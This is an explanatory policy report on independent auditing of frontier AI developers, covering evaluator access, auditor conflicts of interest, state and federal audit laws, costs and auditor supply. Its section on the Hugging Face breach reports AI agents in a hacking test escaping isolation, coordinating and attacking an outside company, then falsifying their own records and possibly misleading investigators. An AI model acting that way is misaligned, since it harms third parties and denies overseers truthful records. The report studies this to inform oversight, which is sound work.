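A simulated auditor is also much more limited than a human one. It can't follow up a strange answer with a better question, read a company's emails or interview an engineer. None of the probes retrained a model or used gradients to attack it, which are two of Casper and colleagues' main reasons for wanting white-box access. "Computing power" here meant the size of the probe, which mattered little for lie detection. That finding doesn't apply to the budget for running the target model, which made a large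 difference to AISI's cyber results.

Access helped more in an experiment with human auditors, a 2025 "auditing game" by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues that Goyal and colleagues cite. Teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. This is closer to a real audit because the teams could choose their own methods. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference, and the other team's failure could also be due to skill or luck.

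### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry that followed and the limits on the investigators' access.

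Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI beforehand, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

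The researchers couldn't query the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore rerun the situation with small changes to see what had caused the behaviour. The researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to ask for each set of records.

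During the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. METR suspected that the set was incomplete, so it took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript each came from. Most of those transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to more than 90 per cent.

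With the larger set, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR would have missed this if it had based its report on the first two visits.

The inquiry also needed a lot of computing power. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in six days, mostly to have AI agents go through transcripts that were too long for three people to read. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that METR didn't notice for some time and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

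OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. However, METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that its decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

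### Why developers refuse access, and the replies

Developers' most obvious fear is losing trade secrets, and keeping the weights on the company's own servers doesn't remove this risk. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and gradients could reveal more. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

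Other reasons for limiting access concern safety, privacy and staff time. A version of the model without safeguards would help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help people get past it. Training data and user records can contain personal information. Supervising visitors takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

One reply is to have auditors examine the model on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to examine facilities. The company can give auditors a secure room and temporary accounts, and log everything they open. Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors under strict legal duties need not be a greater risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire.

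Auditors who work on-site can lose access to evidence before they finish their report. In METR's inquiry, the researchers wrote parts of their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look at the transcripts. In a few places they had to say that they weren't sure whether a quotation was complete or whether an agent had carried out its plan.

Remote access through a controlled interface would let an auditor study a model without receiving a copy of its weights. The auditor would send in an analysis, the company's servers would run it on the real model, and only the results would come back. Casper and colleagues describe one version in which the auditor first develops its tests on a mock model and mock data. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return, since some combinations of the model's internal numbers would let the auditor reconstruct the weights.

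A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer where the auditor's test and the company's model can run together without either side seeing the other's material. Cryptographic proofs could also confirm that a company ran a particular test on a particular model while keeping both secret. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must handle large computations more efficiently before auditors can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

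As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model. They report, however, that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how those safeguards work. Most of the evidence for the benefits of white-box access comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

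Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise for the auditor any material that is too sensitive to share at all. METR's trouble with its analysis agents is a reason for caution, because an auditor who can't see the original material couldn't catch a misleading summary.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

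Anthropic has taken at least two steps since then. That month it announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture, which Goyal and colleagues cite. In October it let METR's researchers work in its offices, but they could not see the architecture of its models and so did not have full white-box access. OpenAI's monitoring pilot and the Hugging Face inquiry both ended before Altman made his pledge, so neither counts towards fulfilling it.

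Embedding researchers at the company could solve some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. A researcher who is there every day can learn which records exist, ask for missing ones early and check a quotation before publishing it. But a company can host only a few of them. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a much larger group of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent.

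## Who may audit, who pays and what is published

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its internal models and safeguards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of a research team and choose which employees the team spoke to. Apollo was to spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

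These assessments are voluntary, but making audits compulsory would not remove the problem. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both leave developers to hire their own auditors.

### The conflict of interest

A company that receives a harsh report can hire a different auditor next year, and other companies may prefer an auditor known for leniency. Auditors therefore have a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes them. They can also save money by testing less, because a client who only wants a certificate won't complain.

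Credit ratings are a well-documented example of this kind of failure. Many companies pay the agencies that rate the safety of their bonds. Griffin and Tang, cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

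### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from audits of industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, requiring audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

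Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

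- **Assignment:** the researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
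- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The remaining 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran repeat checks at a sample of these plants without warning their auditors.

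Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the repeat checks found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't simply be due to better auditors joining the trial.

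The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for the worst polluters, so they had the most to lose from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits.

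The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but they hadn't randomised that change separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. Checks would be only a weak incentive if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and assigning auditors would not be enough if the fee didn't cover a proper audit.

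### How far the results apply to AI

The old Gujarat system is a warning for AI legislation because auditors filed false reports on a large scale despite certification, rotation and the threat of losing the right to audit.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. An inspector could repeat an AI auditor's test of a safety filter in a similar way, if the company had kept the version the auditor tested. But no instrument measures whether a developer's precautions are adequate, and two honest auditors could disagree about that. If their pay depended on matching a second opinion, they might try to guess that opinion rather than give their own.

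Random assignment also works better with many auditors and clients. The trial had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. There are few frontier developers and a shortage of qualified auditors, so a regulator might have only two or three candidates for each audit. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where learning this is expensive.

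Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator punished serious violations. About a tenth of the plants that submitted audits had their electricity or water cut off at least once in the year before the trial. The regulator was also unusually cooperative, approving the reforms and joining the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. An AI regulator that rarely imposed penalties could receive accurate audits without making any company safer.

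### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405 is one of the two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026. From January 2029, it bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the agency to open the registry in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law, so an audit done only to comply with Illinois law probably wouldn't count.

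The law bars an auditor from auditing a company if the two have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably impair the auditor's independence. It doesn't treat reasonable pay for the audit as a conflict in itself, so companies can go on choosing and paying their auditors.

Auditors can't review their own work. For example, a firm that designed a developer's filter for dangerous biology questions could not audit that filter. An audit team also can't include anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

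The restriction on moving in the other direction, from auditor to company, is much weaker. An auditor can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before joining the company, but legislators removed this requirement, so an auditor can now apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions.

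Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years. If a model causes serious harm several years after an audit, investigators could check what the auditor saw. Each report must also describe any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, which would make it harder to present a limited audit as a thorough one.

The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, and can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Audit firms can't punish employees who report them. But the law depends on complaints and doesn't provide for routine repeat checks. In this respect, California's system is closer to the old Gujarat system than to the reformed one. A lenient audit may suit both the company and the auditor, leaving only a whistleblower to complain.

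The other law, SB 813, adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors. The state can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, any changes in how it is run, and any funding that could affect its independence. The agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for granting, suspending and ending IVO status.

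SB 813 also gives companies a reason to buy a voluntary audit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the fact that it had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but a court could count the audit in the company's favour.

An early version of the bill went much further, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A certificate would therefore have been very valuable even if the audit behind it was poor, which would have increased demand for lenient auditors.

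### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would need a federal licence, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An IVO could subcontract specialist work but would remain responsible for it. It could not make material misrepresentations in its reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

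Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants verifiers to compete and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable. It says competition would improve their methods. In Gujarat, however, auditors competed on price until they typically charged less than a proper audit would cost to carry out. Competition is more likely to improve audits if verifiers fear losing their licences more than losing clients.

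A simple model shows when that would be true. Suppose an IVO has n equally valuable clients, and an honest but harsh report would lose it one of them. If it writes a lenient report instead, there is a probability p that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which would lose it all n clients. Honesty leaves it with n − 1 clients, while leniency leaves it with (1 − p) × n on average. Leniency therefore pays if:

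p < 1/n

Honesty is more profitable for an IVO with ten clients if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent, and for an IVO with two clients if it is above 50 per cent. An IVO with only one client would lose that client whether it was honest or had its status revoked, so the threat of revocation gives it no financial reason to be honest. Only a few developers are large enough to need an IVO under the bill, so IVOs with one or two clients could be common. Real auditors also care about their reputations and about breaking the law, but revocation would be a weak threat in such a small market.

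### Ways to make auditors less dependent

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor.

If a regulator assigned the auditor, the company could not replace it after a bad report. The regulator would also have to set or approve the fee, since a company could otherwise limit the audit by paying too little. The regulator would need to avoid assigning an auditor with close ties to one of the company's competitors, which could be difficult because there are so few auditors.

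To fund the audits, each covered developer could pay a levy into a central pool, perhaps in proportion to its spending on AI. This would do little good if developers could still choose their auditors. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their pool themselves, so the trial didn't test whether an industry would accept a levy. A flat fee would suit AI audits less well than pollution readings, because developers differ so much in size and in how many models they run.

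Government auditors have no clients to lose, but governments struggle to recruit them. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and nearly 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates go directly into the private sector. Government reviews can also be secretive. The Trump administration told a handful of technology firms at a meeting that it would not publish its framework for voluntary model reviews, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Industry figures worried that firms not at the meeting would know too little about the framework to take part.

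Insurers have a financial reason to want strict audits, because they may have to pay for damage that a lenient audit fails to prevent. But this applies only to harms that the policy covers, and only up to the policy's limit, which a catastrophe could easily exceed. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require frontier companies that bid for public contracts to have explicit AI cover.

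The United States chose to supervise financial auditors without changing who pays them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can decide who may audit, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

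Such a body could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It would need access to the developers' systems and the auditors' files, and companies would probably object to sharing their secrets with another group. It would still be easier to add to the Illinois law than assignment or a levy, because developers could keep hiring their own auditors. The evidence is stronger for combining assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks, although it comes from a single trial in a very different industry.

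### Who sees the audit report

A company's board needs enough detail from an audit to order repairs, and a regulator needs enough evidence to enforce the law. Customers and the public mainly need to know the conclusion and how far they can rely on it. The laws and proposals divide the information differently:

| Measure | Company | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Full report | Report on request | High-level summary |
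| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Full report | Redacted report | Redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Full report | Full report, at the same time as the company | Redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Full report | No routine copy | No publication required |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Full report to the board and executives | Full report in some cases | Summary or redacted report |

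In Illinois, the company publishes the summary, so it could play down bad findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm the summary is fair, which would reduce this risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not press for changes to the final version before officials saw it. The compliance audit is weaker in this respect because officials would receive the same redacted report as the public.

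### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had been privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

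According to these people, the companies feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies also had a lot of money at stake, since both were hoping for trillion-dollar valuations and might soon sell shares to the public.

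Evaluators replied that their findings are useful only if people can trust them. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure in its report on the Hugging Face breach.

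The two sides' demands conflict most when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might both make a model commercially valuable and cause it to start deceiving its users. If the company removes the method from the report, readers may be unable to judge the auditor's conclusion.

Anthropic told Reuters that the news agency's account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. This distinction could matter for Faculty, the Accenture business Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's reporting terms were still under discussion. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks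 with some evaluators had developed between 5 and 8 October.

OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. However, METR and Redwood Research said they had edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. Under it, the evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

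The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The company could correct errors and supply more evidence, but the published report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. This approach would work best for details that could help an attacker. To rule on trade secrets, the companies' main concern in the October talks, the reviewer would also need authority and commercial knowledge. The White House Accord, signed shortly before the Reuters report, called for independent evaluation but didn't specify how the reviews should work.

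## What audits cost and whether enough auditors exist

From January 2028, Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The fee will be small compared with their revenue, but they could lose much more if an audit delays a new model. Developers may also have more trouble finding qualified auditors than paying them.

### The auditor's fee

Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate" that an audit at their first assurance level (AAL-1), which relies heavily on the company's own statements, would cost between $300,000 and $600,000. An AAL-2 audit, in which the auditor gathers direct evidence over several months, might cost $1 million or more. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, continuous access and specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to all these figures. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, which endorsed the Illinois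 audit bill, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He therefore has an interest in showing that audits are affordable.

The staffing of one recent project gives a rough check on audit costs. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. That is 24 person-months of work, which would cost $600,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person per year, including overheads.

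The Apollo project covers only one kind of risk. A full audit would also have to cover weapons, cybersecurity and how managers make decisions. If it took three times as much work, it would need six person-years and cost $1.8 million. The AAL-2 estimate therefore looks reasonable as a minimum, but a company with many models could pay much more.

### What the developer spends

The developer also has to pay for its own employees' time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than documents. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given nothing. If 50 employees each spent 30 hours giving interviews and finding records, at an assumed $300 an hour, their time would cost the developer $450,000.

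Computing costs depend on what the auditor does. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one cyber test with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens would cost $1,000. Reading what the agents did can cost far more. METR used about $400,000 of credits in six days during the Hugging Face inquiry. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for the research group's computing budget alone.

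Limited access to a model can hold up an audit even when there is enough money to pay for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time available.

Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost at least $500,000, about as much as an AAL-1 audit.

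The cost of secure facilities is the hardest to estimate. A developer can lend auditors offices and laptops, as Anthropic did for METR, but auditors also have to protect their own systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor that held several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target and would need to spend more on security.

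### The bill as a share of revenue

With a $1 million fee, $450,000 of staff time and $400,000 of computing, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1.85 million before any spending on secure facilities. The table compares costs for a developer at the Illinois threshold and one with a hundred times the revenue.

| Cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 fee of $600,000 | 0.12 per cent | 0.0012 per cent |
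| AAL-2 fee of $1 million | 0.2 per cent | 0.002 per cent |
| AAL-2 fee, staff time and computing, $1.85 million | 0.37 per cent | 0.0037 per cent |
| AAL-3, assumed to cost $5 million a year | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

The larger company would probably pay more than the figure in the table because it has more models and staff to examine. Even if its AAL-2 bill were ten times that figure, it would be less than 0.04 per cent of revenue.

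Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay a fine no larger than the audit fee it saved. The higher fines for later violations and the bad publicity would give it more reason to comply.

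### The cost of a month's delay

Suppose a new model would raise a developer's monthly revenue by 20 per cent, an audit holds up its release for one month, and the company never recovers the lost sales. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $41.7 million a month:

0.20 × $41.7 million = about $8.3 million

The delay would cost more than eight times the $1 million fee, or 1.7 per cent of the year's revenue. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same assumptions give a loss of about $833 million. The cost of delay grows in proportion to revenue, while the fee grows much more slowly.

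These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the new model raised revenue by only 5 per cent, the smaller developer would lose about $2.1 million. If half of the extra revenue would have been spent running the model for customers, the loss in profit would be half as large. Customers might also wait a month and then buy. But a developer could lose customers for years if a rival released a better model during the delay.

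Neither the Illinois audit nor the yearly compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act has to finish before a release, so neither has to delay one. Delays would arise if a company promised to wait for the auditor, or if Congress required a review before release, as Gottheimer's bill proposes. Companies already seem reluctant to spend time on testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model when they used to get weeks.

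Auditors could avoid much of the delay by starting earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training because a model with the wrong goals could cause harm before its release. Auditors who have followed a model for months have less left to check when the company wants to release it. But they would need access for longer, which would raise the fee.

### How many auditors there are

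Airia's *Illinois SB 315 is a governance framework* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as examples of companies the Illinois law covers. At six person-years per audit, auditing these five every year would take 30 person-years annually. If the law came to cover 15 developers, the audits would take 90 person-years annually.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Five yearly audits would therefore occupy more than three-fifths of its staff, who also do research. METR lists eight reviews or tests of individual developers' work between March and early November 2026, six of them on Anthropic and two on OpenAI. Its cross-company report in the spring also covered Google and Meta.

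Funding for AI evaluators is growing quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At $300,000 per person per year, $71 million would pay for 47 people for five years if METR spent nothing on computing. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Even so, Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now".

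Developers are drawing on the same small group of organisations. METR is one of OpenAI's four new assessors and will run two separate assessments there, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also has six people at Anthropic. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations.

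Not all of these organisations could carry out a legally required audit. Illinois requires auditors to have appropriate expertise and to be free of specified conflicts of interest, according to Cooley (2026). Another of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, will help the company find faults in models during training, so if it later audited those models, it could be reviewing the results of its own advice. AISI has strong technical teams, but it is a British government body and doesn't sell compliance audits to American companies. AVERI could add some capacity, though much of its work so far has been on policy and demonstrating methods.

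Accounting, consulting and security firms have many more people. Accenture, for example, is working with Anthropic, which pays it directly. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance services, according to *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article by its chief executive, Desai. Such firms know how to sample records and check security controls, but they would still need people who understand how a model can mislead its testers.

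The shortage of auditors is greatest in particular skills. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines for policymakers list experts in subjects including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. A lead auditor could hire specialists for each part, but several developers may want the same few people in the same month.

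Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, since they already have many of the technical skills, and creating an accreditation scheme with a basic level and extra certificates for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. They also warn that auditors could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees and might refuse to examine the riskiest models. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

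In early December 2026, Illinois's audit requirement was only 13 months from taking effect. California's ban on unregistered auditors starts a year later, in January 2029, and could leave fewer auditors for audits under Californian law if firms are slow to register. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that the audits Illinois requires have no standard method, no recognised class of auditors and no agreed rules of evidence. The association opposes separate state rules, but independent experts make much the same complaint.

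### The 2026 forecasts and what happened

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues forecast when auditors would be able to work at each assurance level. By December, progress at the second level was real but patchy:

| Level | Forecast in January 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Already achievable | Several outside reviews completed |
| AAL-2 | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods | Similar depth on single topics; no agreed standard |
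| AAL-3 | Possibly early 2027, if significant investment began soon | Employee-like access for one evaluator at Anthropic, with limits |
| AAL-4 | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Hardware checks and surprise inspections still at the proposal stage |

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is probably the closest to AAL-2, but it covered only one subject and came a few months later than forecast.

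Protection for secrets has improved. AVERI ran a pilot with Google in which the company could not see the evaluator's test questions, according to MINT Lab. Google's researchers expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. But Krywko found that auditors still had no standards in September.

AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. METR's donors could meet that condition, but the white-box access it also requires is a bigger obstacle, since even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is also setting up three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

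OpenAI's new assessors can see source code and training data when their project needs them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that they lacked the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. AAL-3 therefore looks unlikely by early 2027. The first Illinois audits will probably resemble AAL-1 or AAL-2, which are poor at detecting deliberate deception.

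### Whether audits favour large companies

The Illinois threshold addresses much of the concern that fixed audit fees will protect companies already at the frontier from competition, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to spend 0.2 per cent of it on an audit.

The FRONTIER Act would include companies with much less revenue. A developer could qualify with just over $50 million of revenue in three years, or about $17 million a year. A $1 million audit would take about 6 per cent of a year's revenue. But the developer would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in those three years. The audit would add at most about 0.3 per cent to its average yearly AI spending, so investors who can fund a frontier model can also fund the audit.

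A shortage of auditors could harm newcomers more than the fee. If the best auditors have long engagements at OpenAI and Anthropic, a smaller developer may have to wait or hire someone less respected. With no standard yet in place, the large companies are also deciding what access evaluators get. A standard that copied their arrangements might suit a company with thousands of employees better than one with a hundred.

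Audits could also help new developers. A bank or hospital may trust a well-known developer on reputation alone, but a less familiar developer could use a credible audit to show that its safeguards work. This benefit depends on the audit's quality, since customers would learn nothing from a certificate that every company gets easily.

### Whether a hurried market leads to box-ticking

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assessors then find it harder to persuade the company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, worries about voluntary tests that companies carry out for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both could be right, because a law can force a company to open its records and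 repeat a test but can't make its engineers volunteer their doubts.

Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competing auditors will always put speed and low cost ahead of safety. He points out that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000, less than the estimated fee for one AAL-2 audit. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. An AI regulator would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it banned one of three capable auditors, some developers might be unable to get an audit.

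Detailed rules could make box-ticking worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will aim for whatever an audit measures, even if the measure stops reflecting safety. They also warn that official standards take years to update, while models change within months. But if the rules are too loose, companies can shop for a favourable opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals stable and letting auditors change the methods. For example, a rule could require auditors to find out whether a model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker, without fixing the list of attacks.

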